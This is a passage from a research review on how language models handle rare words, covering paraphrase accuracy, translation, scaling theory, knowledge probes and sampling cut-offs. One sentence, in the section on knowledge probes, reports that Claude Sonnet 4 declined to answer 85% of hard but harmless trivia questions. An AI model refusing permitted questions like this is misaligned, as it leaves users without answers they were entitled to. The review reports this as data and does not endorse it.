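Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, came closer to a fair test by comparing common and uncommon wordings of the same questions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, wrote ten versions of each sentence in simpler, more common words and ten in less common ones. The researchers then selected the versions with the highest and lowest frequency. They defined the frequency of a sentence with *K* words as

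(*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*_K)^(1/*K*)

where *f*ₖ is the frequency of the *k*th word. This is a geometric mean, and ranking sentences by it is the same as ranking them by the average Zipf value of their words.

For maths and translation, three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared the two versions with the original. The researchers kept a sentence only if all three were sure the meaning was the same. This left 738 of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and 526 of 1,012 sentences for translation. The researchers also tested commonsense questions and requests that required a model to choose a suitable software tool. The table shows accuracy with the less common wording, then with the more common wording.

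| Task | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.7% → 68.7% | 63.6% → 71.5% | 80.5% → 88.8% |
| Commonsense | 67.5% → 69.7% | 70.4% → 72.4% | 75.3% → 77.0% |
| Choosing a tool | 60.5% → 66.7% | 61.4% → 64.0% | not tested |

Each model solved about 60 more maths problems with the common wording. The other results are weaker evidence. With the common wording, the models correctly answered 10 to 13 more of the 575 commonsense questions and correctly handled 3 to 7 more of the 114 tool requests.

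Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, common wording raised maths accuracy by 5.2 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 7.6 points in the 72-billion-parameter model.

Word frequency may not have caused the whole difference. Models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B normally solve more than 90% of GSM8K, but here Qwen2.5-72B solved only 68.6% of the problems even in common wording. Either the rewording damaged many of the problems or the marking was unusually strict. If the rewording was at fault, it could easily have damaged the version with unusual words more.

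Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved a problem in the less common wording, it solved the common version too. This is surprising across hundreds of problems, because even a trivial change to a prompt usually corrects a few wrong answers as well as introducing a few new errors.

The less common versions were also harder to read. The maths problems rose from a US school grade of 4.4 to 6.4 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses the length of words and sentences. Longer words could explain part of that increase, but the sentences also had a somewhat deeper grammatical structure. For translation, the researchers compared 144 pairs of equal depth, and common wording still did better. They didn't publish a similar check for maths.

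Finally, most of the unusual wording wasn't rare by the usual cutoff. In one example, "Two songs from the movie" became "Two musical selections from the cinematic production". The phrase is stilted, but a model that can solve maths problems can surely handle the word *cinematic*. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of inflated wording than about the effect of rare words such as *sennight*.

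The paper's appendix also contains a proof that the more common of two paraphrases tends to have a lower loss, under assumptions about how well the model has learned word frequencies. A lower loss means that the model predicts the wording better, which doesn't show that it will answer the common version more accurately.

### Do large models translate rare words correctly?

Translation is a stricter test in one respect, because a model usually has to deal with every word in a sentence. Someone who doesn't know what a costermonger is can still add up a costermonger's apples, but can't translate the word.

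In *Salute the Classic* (2024), Pang, Ye and colleagues tested large language models on the challenges that Koehn and Knowles set out in 2017. They trained two versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, to translate German into English, and compared them with a conventional translation system trained on 10 million sentence pairs. For each German word, they checked how often the English words produced for it appeared in a human translation. The second row of the table combines five of their groups, weighted by the number of words in each.

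| German word's occurrences | Number of words | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 to 16 | 129 | 32% | 43% | 48% |
| 2,000 to 3,999 | 380 | 66% | 68% | 60% |
| At least 64,000 | 2,658 | 67% | 68% | 61% |

The Llama models did better than the conventional system on common words but worse on rare ones. The smaller Llama model failed to translate *blätterlos* (leafless), for example, while the conventional system at least produced "leaflessly". But the groups of rare words are small. One of the five in the second row has only 11 words.

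Pang and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that stronger models have more trouble with rare words. They trained the larger Llama model on 10,000 sentence pairs and the smaller one on 100,000, so the larger model may have done worse on rare words because it had seen fewer translations.

Accuracy also depended on how the system chose its words. These results used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and looks for the most probable one. When the smaller Llama model instead drew words according to their probabilities, with a setting that strongly favored the most likely ones, its accuracy on unseen words rose from 49% to 56%, but its accuracy on common words fell. Beam search may therefore have caused some of the mistakes with rare words by favoring common alternatives, even though the model had a suitable translation.

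We can infer little about current models from these results. German made up only 0.17% of Llama 2's roughly 2 trillion training tokens, but that is still about 3.4 billion tokens, about as much text as BERT had in English.

Lu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on translation from English into 100 languages. DeepSeek-V3 had higher BLEU scores with common wording in 99 of them, and GPT-4o-mini did in 95. DeepSeek-V3's Spanish score rose from 10.4 to 14.9.

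But much of this difference could come from the scoring. BLEU compares the model's translation with a human translation of the original sentence, not of the reworded one. In one example, the model accurately translated "musical selections from the cinematic production" into Serbian as musical numbers from a film production, but it lost points because the human translator had written about songs from the film.

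The rewording could also change the meaning, despite the checks. In another example, the original sentence said that feral children may have experienced "severe child abuse". In the less common version, they were "untamed" and had undergone "intense child exploitation". Exploitation isn't the same as abuse, and an untamed child isn't necessarily feral, so the two sentences should be translated differently, however common their words are.

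### Improbable answers and unusual tasks

Models may make more errors when the right answer is unusual than when the question is. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that a model trained mainly on next-token prediction (autoregression) will do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks with a single correct answer. One was a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, *dog* becomes *qbt*. Anyone who follows the rule can decode an odd sentence as easily as an ordinary one. GPT-4 couldn't:

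| What varied | Task | Accuracy, probable or common case | Accuracy, improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The answer | Decode a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The question | Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| The task | Translate into Pig Latin, usual or rare variant | 42% | 23% |

The third row comes closest to measuring the effect of a rare word in a question. GPT-4 encoded both probable and improbable sentences, but the answer was a string of scrambled letters in either case. Across their experiments, McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the question mattered less than that of the answer. This suggests that a model would have more difficulty producing a rare word than reading one.

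That inference is tentative, because a sentence can be improbable without containing rare words, as when common words appear in a strange order. The researchers also deliberately used simple prompts so that they could compare easier and harder cases. They did not claim that the models were incapable of the harder ones.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same researchers then tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that worked through a problem in writing before answering. They found it much more accurate but still sensitive to probability. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

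Unusual tasks had a smaller effect, which sometimes appeared only in the number of tokens the model used. When o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, it was right every time. When it used the second letters, a much less common task, it was right 99.9% of the time but used far more tokens. On some harder tasks, the less common version also lowered its accuracy. For example, when every word began with *i*, it was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

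Similarly, a reasoning model might answer the question about sennights correctly but take longer, perhaps because it first had to recall what the rare word meant. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would miss the extra time.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. McCoy and colleagues suggested that letting a model run code might avoid the problem, because a program decodes a cipher the same way whatever the message. Many current chatbots can run code.

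### Does a definition fix the mistakes?

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to the question about sennights, but the right one after the prompt explains that a sennight is a week. Then the model could already do the arithmetic and lacked only the meaning of the word. If it still fails with the definition, something else is causing the error.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) applies this test to terms with a special meaning in a particular community or document. For example, in decentralised finance (DeFi), which runs financial services on blockchains, a "whale" is someone who holds a large amount of a cryptocurrency. The models tested included DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model from 2026. The last column below shows the net reduction in wrong answers.

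| Source of the terms | Accuracy without definitions | Accuracy with definitions | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossaries on Reddit | 65.7% | 93.2% | 80% |
| Decentralised finance | 67.2% | 94.0% | 82% |
| Contracts | 78.7% | 84.0% | 25% |

For the first two sources, most mistakes came from not knowing the term. On the DeFi questions, definitions corrected 70 wrong answers and made only 3 right answers wrong. Some of these questions may have asked for little more than the meaning of the term, in which case the definition nearly gave away the answer.

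The researchers also had the model explain a term in its own words, without seeing the source. On some of the questions, this didn't help as the source's definition had. In those cases, the model apparently needed outside information, not just a reminder of a meaning it had already stored.

Definitions helped much less with contracts, where three quarters of the errors remained. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* lists faulty questions, incomplete definitions and mistakes in applying them as possible reasons, but its results don't show how much each contributed. Definitions also had little effect on two public tests that use contracts, changing the score for finding particular clauses by at most 0.3 points and accuracy in judging whether a contract supports a statement by at most 1.1 points. A definition can help only if the model hasn't already learned the term's meaning and the answer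 depends on it.

This is useful evidence about unfamiliar terms but not direct evidence about rare words, because many of the terms are common words used in a specialized sense. A model may have seen *whale* millions of times and still misunderstand it in a discussion of cryptocurrency. *Pusillanimous*, by contrast, is rare, but every large dictionary defines it. Singh and colleagues found that even small recent models can usually define such words, so adding definitions to the prompt should make little difference.

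Translation may be an exception, particularly into or out of languages with less training text. In a 2025 study cited by Lu and colleagues, some of the same researchers found that explaining low-frequency words to a model improved its translations.

Replacing a rare word with a common synonym, instead of defining it, saves the model from having to connect the word to its definition. The maths experiment in *Adam's Law* in effect tested this, and accuracy rose by about eight points. But it had no version that kept the unusual words and added their definitions, so there is no way to tell whether the models misunderstood individual words, lost track of the problem in the stilted phrasing, or correctly answered a question whose meaning had changed.

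## Has the gap shrunk as models have grown?

Larger models predict rare words better than smaller ones, and more training text also helps. But the difference in loss between rare and common words shrinks in some comparisons and grows slightly in others, so it is less clear that the gap is closing. Nearly all of this evidence is about prediction. White and Arase studied grammar and found that larger models were not consistently less affected by rare words. Singh and colleagues studied meaning and found that larger models kept more of their definitions after compression, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

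### Size, text and training methods

A model from 2026 usually has more parameters than one from 2020 and was trained on more text with newer methods. Comparing the two can't show which of these changes affected errors on rare words, so researchers compare models that differ in fewer ways.

The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same roughly 300 billion tokens and published copies saved during training. Comparing the finished models shows the effect of size, and comparing saved copies of one model shows the effect of further training on new text. The effect of newer methods is harder to isolate. The closest comparison is between models of equal size from different years, but those usually differ in their training text too.

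### Why does it take so much to learn rare things?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a simple explanation for why returns diminish. (The title refers to knowledge that comes in separate units, not to compression.) They suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate items, each a fact or a skill, and that a model learns the most common items first. A prediction needs item *k* with probability

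*p*ₖ = *k*^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where α is a positive number and ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a steeper version of Zipf's law. Suppose the average loss is *a* when the model has learned the item it needs and *b* when it hasn't. A model that has learned the *n* most common items then has a loss of

*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (the sum of *p*ₖ over all *k* > *n*)

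For large *n*, adding up *k*^−(1+α) over the remaining items gives about *n*^−α/α. The part of the loss that further learning could remove is therefore

*L*ₙ − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) × *n*^−α / (α ζ(1+α))

To halve the share of predictions that need an item it lacks, the model must learn 2^(1/α) times as many items, or four times as many if α is 0.5. At that α, the share is 7.7% with 100 items learned, 3.8% with 400, and 0.8% with 10,000.

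If every item takes up the same number of parameters, halving the removable loss also takes four times as many parameters. It takes even more text if the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each item. An item ten times rarer, or one step down the Zipf scale, then requires ten times as much text. With four times as many items to learn, the rarest is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer than before, so the model needs eight times as much text.

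Real models improve more slowly than in this example. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models' total loss falls with size with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, quadrupling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly 4,200 times as many parameters. The largest of the seven models they tested didn't fit the trend, and they left it out of the measurement.

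The derivation is best treated as a rough approximation. On artificial data with 500 tasks of unequal frequency, small networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, each one quite suddenly. But on ordinary text, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of in a single drop. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many items gradually and in parallel.

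The items also can't be words, unless the theory leaves something out. Word frequencies roughly follow 1/*k*, which corresponds to an α of zero. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the theory then predicts an exponent of zero, which doesn't match what researchers observe. It also finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. In the paper's alternative, an optimiser similar to Adam reaches item *n* after a time proportional to *n*. If α is 0.5, halving the removable loss would then take four times as many training steps, rather than eight times as many. This fits the finding by Kunstner and colleagues that Adam learns infrequent tokens much faster than gradient descent does.

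### Which words do larger models predict better?

Less common words benefit most from a larger model, according to Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*. They tested 25 models from four families, including GPT-2 and Pythia. The largest had 66 billion parameters. The test texts were stories, newspaper editorials, an Agatha Christie novel and some short passages. Other researchers had already recorded how long people spent reading each word of these texts.

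Oh and colleagues divided the words into fifths by frequency, counting a word every time someone read it. The difference in surprisal between small and large models was greatest for the least frequent fifth. The largest models gave these words much lower surprisal than people's reading times suggested, which is why surprisal from a large model predicts reading times less accurately than surprisal from a small one.

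The saved copies of the Pythia models show when this difference appeared:

| Training steps | Tokens seen | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 | 0.5 billion | All sizes mainly learned frequent tokens |
| Up to 1,000 | 2 billion | All sizes began to learn less frequent tokens, with little difference between them |
| From 2,000 | 4 billion | Larger models pulled ahead |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | The rarer the words, the larger the difference between sizes |

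Model size therefore made little difference on rare words until the models had been trained on several billion tokens. After that, small models improved more slowly, while large ones kept improving.

To find out how larger models predict rare words better, Oh and colleagues hid all but the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each word in the least frequent fifth. This raised surprisal more for larger models, so they had been relying more on distant context. But they still predicted these words better with only nine tokens, so they had also learned more about which words occur close together.

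The study shows that larger models are better with uncommon words, but it doesn't measure words as rare as *recondite* separately. Many of the words in its least frequent fifth were not rare by the usual cutoff. Kim found that the 2,500 most common words make up about three quarters of web text, so that fifth probably starts not far beyond them, at a Zipf value of around 4.

### Is most of the gain on common words?

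Kim seems to say the opposite, concluding that a larger model mainly gets better at predicting common words. The two conclusions are compatible if one is about the loss on each word and the other is about the total. An invented example shows how:

| | Share of text | Loss per word, smaller model | Loss per word, larger model | Reduction in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 99% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.297 |
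| Rare words | 1% | 11.0 | 9.5 | 0.015 |

The loss on a rare word falls by 1.5 nats, five times as much as the loss on a common word. Yet common words account for 95% of the reduction in total loss because they occur far more often. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* makes the related argument that existing evaluation practices hide how models handle infrequent knowledge.

The invented numbers are close to what Kim measured. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens and the same amount of training text, increasing a model from 85 million to 450 million parameters (not counting embeddings) lowered the loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.18 to 9.69 nats and the loss on the 2,500 most common words from 4.07 to 3.77. The gap in loss between the two groups shrank by 1.2 nats. The larger model gave the average rare word more than four times as much probability and the average common word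 about a third more.

Kim also trained the smaller model on several times as much text, so it is possible to compare the effects of size and text. The table shows how far the loss per word fell, in nats:

| Change | 24,000 tokens: common | 24,000 tokens: rare | 196,000 tokens: common | 196,000 tokens: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as many parameters | 0.30 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Several times as much text | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 1.61 |

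Rare words gained more than common ones in all four cases. Extra parameters helped them more when the tokeniser split them into common pieces, while extra text helped more when the token list included more of them as whole words, probably because those tokens had previously had too few examples. The comparison between parameters and text is only approximate because the two were not increased equally.

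A third set of results, for the Pythia models, also fits the findings of Oh and colleagues better than Kim's summary suggests. Total loss fell from 4.32 nats in the model with 160 million parameters to 2.51 in the one with 1 billion. Kim reports that the 2,500 most common words accounted for about 48% of the loss in the smaller model and almost 70% in the larger. By these figures, the loss from those words fell from about 2.1 nats to 1.8, while the loss from all other words fell from 2.2 to 0.8. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from outside the 2,500 most common words. The share of loss from less common words shrank because the larger model predicted them better, although Kim describes it as effectively ignoring the loss on rare words.

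### Does the improvement continue in larger models?

Another of Kim's comparisons is less encouraging. It covers Pythia and OLMo-2, a newer family of open models, at about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Here the rare words are the 10,000 least frequent on a list of 333,333 words from a trillion words of web text.

| Model | Loss on common words | Loss on rare words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3.01 | 4.99 | 1.98 |
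| Pythia 7B | 2.55 | 4.93 | 2.38 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.60 | 4.27 | 1.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.20 | 4.19 | 1.99 |

In both families, the larger model was much better on common words and hardly better on rare ones, so the gap grew by 0.3 to 0.4 nats.

This may be a real limit for very rare words. The list includes only words that occurred at least 10,000 times in the trillion, so the last 10,000 words on it probably have Zipf values only a little above 1. They are far rarer than most of the words in the study by Oh and colleagues. Larger models could be improving on moderately uncommon words while making little progress on very rare ones.

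But the rare-word figures are hard to interpret. A predictor that used only frequency would have a loss of about 18 nats on a word with a Zipf value of 1, and in Kim's other experiments the loss on rare words was about 9.7 nats or more. The average here is below 5, so it may be the loss per token instead of per word. If a typical rare word has four tokens, a reduction of 0.06 nats per token would be about 0.24 nats per word, which is still less than the gain on common words. The rarest words in a list taken from web pages also probably include many misspellings and names, which don't become much more predictable with a better knowledge of English.

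The newer OLMo-2 1B had a rare-word loss of 4.27 nats, compared with 4.93 for Pythia 7B, a model about seven times as large. Their losses on common words were almost equal. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts rare words. The comparison doesn't identify why OLMo-2 did better, because its developers used more training text, a longer token list and newer methods.

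### Do larger models know more rare facts?

Researchers have studied the effect of model size more thoroughly for rare facts than for rare words. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. With 10,000 such documents, it answered more than 55% correctly.

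The questions about rare facts were not inherently harder, since people who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing these documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection.

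On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, larger models were more accurate, but accuracy rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do well on rare facts. They expected little benefit from collecting a few times more text, partly because different collections cover much the same facts. Systems that looked up documents before answering were more promising.

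The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it was based on models released by 2022 and on the assumption that only their size would change. A 2026 study tested that assumption.

### Do newer models store more facts in the same space?

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Li reasoned that a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem but has to store the year an obscure college opened, so the number of such facts it has stored should indicate how many parameters it has.

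Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, mostly with the help of a language model and public databases. The questions range from easy ones, such as the capital of Portugal, to hard ones, such as when a little-known institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score.

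The gains were largest at the middle levels of difficulty. A tenfold increase added 7 points on the easiest level, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. This is consistent with larger models learning items further down the list. But part of the pattern comes from how the levels were defined, because Li assigned questions to them according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them.

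Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to find out whether newer models stored more knowledge than older ones of the same size. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change, compared with about 2 points a month on a test of graduate-level science questions. Newer methods and larger training sets have thus made small models much better at reasoning without adding noticeably to their store of obscure facts. Letting a model reason in writing before answering didn't help much either, adding 2.3 points on average and lowering the score in some models.

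Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) criticized the first version of the study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagging 131 of its 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of those about computer scientists used names shared by several researchers. They also found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

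Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops 89 questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters, a range too wide to be very useful.

For rare knowledge, the lack of improvement over time matters more than the size of GPT-5.5. When Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis with several different controls, the change always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

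The strongest models still have gaps. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, but leading models answered only about 22% to 28% of the hardest questions. Some low scores reflect declined questions rather than missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, down from 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of fifth-level questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%.

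### Are rare words like rare facts?

When a rare word's spelling gives no clue to its meaning, as with *salsify*, a model has to store the meaning much as it would a rare fact. But there are good reasons not to apply Li's result directly to words.

A model can often work out part of a word's meaning from familiar pieces, as with *unbribable*, or from the sentence around it. But Li deliberately excludes questions whose answers a model could derive. Li also treats vocabulary as part of general language ability, not factual knowledge, and newer methods may store that ability more efficiently.

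Words also need much less space. Li cites estimates that models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If the meanings of 100,000 rare words took 200 bits each, then at 2 bits per parameter they would fit into 10 million parameters, or 1% of a billion-parameter model. A model has many other things to learn and may not use its space this well, but size alone shouldn't prevent it from learning a large dictionary. This fits the finding by Singh and colleagues that models with about 3 billion parameters could define around 90% of rare English words. Obscure people, places and dates aren't limited in number the way words are.

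Models can also recognise a name without being able to give the facts that go with it. In Li's study, they recognised the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but gave the correct founding date only 47% of the time. A famous bridge, for example, may be mentioned on thousands of pages that don't include its opening date. For obscure places and institutions, the figures were 30% and 26%.

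A rare name can even make a fact easier to recall. Among computer scientists with similar citation counts, models recognised 45% of those with uniquely spelled names and 23% of those with common East Asian surnames. A likely reason is that a common name appears in text about many different people. A rare name appears less often, but a larger share of its occurrences refer to the right person. Other differences between the two groups may also have contributed.

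### How long do findings about language models last?

Much of the research on rare words used models that are now several years old, so its results may no longer hold. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models in a paper published on November 2, 2026. Most no longer held or had become substantially weaker within 15 months of publication. In a case study, the rate of made-up references in leading models was at or close to zero.

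None of Turner's examples concerns word frequency, so the study applies to rare words only by analogy. It still gives reason to doubt that the leading models of 2026 fail as BERT did in 2019 or GPT-3.5 did in 2023. But Li's results suggest that a weakness in reasoning can fade quickly even in small models, while a lack of stored facts may persist until the model becomes larger or can look them up.

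## Do models leave out rare words when they write?

A model that can define a rare word may still hardly ever write it. The software that runs the model usually discards the least probable candidates before drawing the next token, and a fitting rare word is often among them. This usually leads to plainer or more repetitive text rather than wrong answers. Some small quantised models do the reverse and use words they can't define. In the strongest models of 2026, the problem is instead word combinations that people seldom use.

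### How does a cut-off remove a fitting word?

Suppose a model has processed "The band played a slow" and gives the next word these probabilities, with one token per word:

| Next word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| song | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| waltz | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| ballad | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| tune | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| number | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| blues | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| march | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| dance | 0.02 | 0.95 |
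| all others, with *dirge* in 25th place at 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

If the software drew from the whole list, it would write "dirge" about once in 1,000 attempts. Three common rules would stop it from ever doing so here:

- **Top-k** keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 20, *dirge* is five places too low.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches *p*. With *p* = 0.9, that is the first six words.
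- **Min-p** keeps every token that has at least a fraction *m* of the top token's probability. With *m* = 0.05, the minimum is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which keeps eight words.

The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under the top-p rule, *song* rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and *dirge* falls to zero.

Developers often set a temperature *T* as well, which makes each probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At a temperature of 0.7, *dirge* goes from 300 to about 3,500 times less probable than *song*, and the top-p rule keeps only five words.

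A cut-off applies to one position at a time, so a word removed at one position can still appear at another. After "At the graveside, the band played a slow", *dirge* might rank second and survive all three rules. When the tokeniser splits a rare word, every piece has to survive, which gives the rules more chances to remove the word. But the later pieces are often nearly certain once the model has chosen the first.

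Developers use these rules because the bottom of the list also contains tokens that make no sense. If such tokens held 2% of the probability at each position, a 100-token reply would contain about two of them on average, and only 13% of replies would have none. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that probability alone can't separate these tokens from rare words that fit.

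### How often would a writer's own word be out of reach?

Garcés Arias and colleagues had five open models with up to 11 billion parameters predict each token in 5,261 passages of fiction, Wikipedia and news. They checked how often top-k and top-p sampling would have excluded the token the writer used. Top-k excluded 18% of the writers' tokens with *k* = 10 and 8% with *k* = 50. Top-p excluded 8% with *p* = 0.9 and 4% with *p* = 0.95.

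These figures result largely from the sampling rules themselves. In a second analysis, a top-p rule that kept 92% of the models' probability removed 8.8% of the writers' tokens, close to the 8% expected if people chose tokens as often as the models predicted. A model could therefore predict human writing very well and still leave out these words once a sampling rule is applied.

The result also depends on the rule. One alternative keeps every token above a fixed minimum probability, however many there are. With the minimum set at 0.0003, this rule removed 4.2% of the writers' tokens, and it would have kept *dirge* in the example above.

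The losses were mainly in words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate test of three GPT-2 models with *k* = 10, the rule removed 42% of the tokens in these words and 12% of those in words such as *the* and *of*. But Garcés Arias and colleagues did not separate rare words from common ones.

### The Word Coverage Score

In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) studied less common words. They randomly chose 100 dictionary words, including *profitable*, *dubious*, *sylvan* and *vulture*, that ranked between 10,000th and 40,000th by frequency in a trillion words of web text. Their Zipf values run from about 2.7 to 3.7, so only 39 are rare by the usual cutoff.

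For each word, the researchers found ten passages in books published before 1919 and gave the models the 256 tokens before the word. The word counted as reachable in a passage if the cut-off removed none of its tokens. The Word Coverage Score is the share of passages in which the word was reachable. The table shows results at the developers' recommended settings, or the nearest ones tested. All the models are open and have fewer than 20 billion parameters.

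| Model | Settings | Word Coverage Score | Words unreachable in all ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | *p* = 0.9, *T* = 0.7 | 23.0% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (base model) | *p* = 0.95, *k* = 64, *T* = 1 | 17.3% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | *p* = 0.95, *T* = 0.7 | 16.0% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | *p* = 0.8, *k* = 20, *T* = 0.7 | 14.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | *p* = 0.8, *k* = 20, *T* = 0.7 | 12.4% | 48% |
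| Gemma-4-E4B-it (tuned for chat) | *p* = 0.95, *k* = 64, *T* = 1 | 5.9% | 57% |

"Erased" is too strong a term for the words in the last column, though Awad and colleagues use it. If every word had a 5.9% chance of surviving in any given passage, 54% of words would survive in none of the ten by chance alone, close to the 57% for the tuned Gemma model. With 100 passages per word, almost every word would survive at least once. For Llama, chance would account for only 7% of words, compared with the actual 31%, so some words are much harder for that model to produce than others.

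The score also counts the author's word as the right answer, although several others might have fit just as well. And modern models may give lower probabilities to the wording of books more than a century old.

Frequency explained little of the difference between words, with a correlation of 0.29 between a word's score and the logarithm of its frequency. *Volley* was reachable in 45% of cases across all models and settings, while *supposedly*, which is several times more common, was reachable in 8%. This is probably because *volley* is a likely word after a phrase such as "fired a", whereas *supposedly* fits in almost any sentence but is seldom needed.

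Training a model to follow instructions lowered the average score slightly, from 29.0% to 27.7%, across matched pairs of models and settings. It lowered the score by a large amount in Gemma 4 but raised it in Gemma 3.

Researchers can't run this test on the strongest models, because it needs the full list of probabilities, which the developers don't release. Users can't always change the cut-offs either. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting that a user sends.

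### Does the finished text contain fewer rare words?

Models do seem to use fewer distinct words than people when they write. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared two collections of 8 million tokens. The one written by people contained 122,758 distinct words, and the one written by a mixture of models contained 46,260. The models' text was still more repetitive after Massaro excluded words and phrases that occurred only once, so misspellings probably don't explain the whole gap. But the models may have covered fewer topics, because their text came from a limited set of prompts.

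A model can underuse thousands of uncommon words while overusing a few others. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that models made less use of specialised terms such as *noncoding* and *catalyzes*. But *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that OpenAI models used *camaraderie*, *palpable* and *tapestry* more than 100 times as often as people.

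In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, rewrite 496 news articles, with mixed results. Average word frequency fell by 7.6%, but average surprisal also fell, by 6.5%, which means the model put less common words where a reader would expect them. The frequency figure is weak evidence about rare words because very common words dominate the average, so using "the" less often would also lower it.

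The rewrites also repeated words less than the originals did. This is compatible with Massaro's result, because each article can use a wide range of words even when thousands of articles draw on much the same vocabulary.

### Why do the strongest models overuse rare sequences?

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine leading or nearly leading models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models held conversations, fixed software bugs and wrote school essays. The researchers counted neighboring word pairs that never occurred in a large reference collection, and measured how improbable the text was under a simple model based on three-word sequences.

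In the first of two comparisons, a program translated each sentence into Japanese and back to produce a paraphrase. For almost all the leading models, the original sentences contained more unrecorded pairs and less probable sequences than the paraphrases. Translation programs favor common phrasing, so human writing would probably show some difference too. But the difference was small or absent for two older Llama models, so translation alone can't explain the leading models' results.

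The second comparison was with 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine models used more rare sequences than the students, but the study had no such comparison with adult writers.

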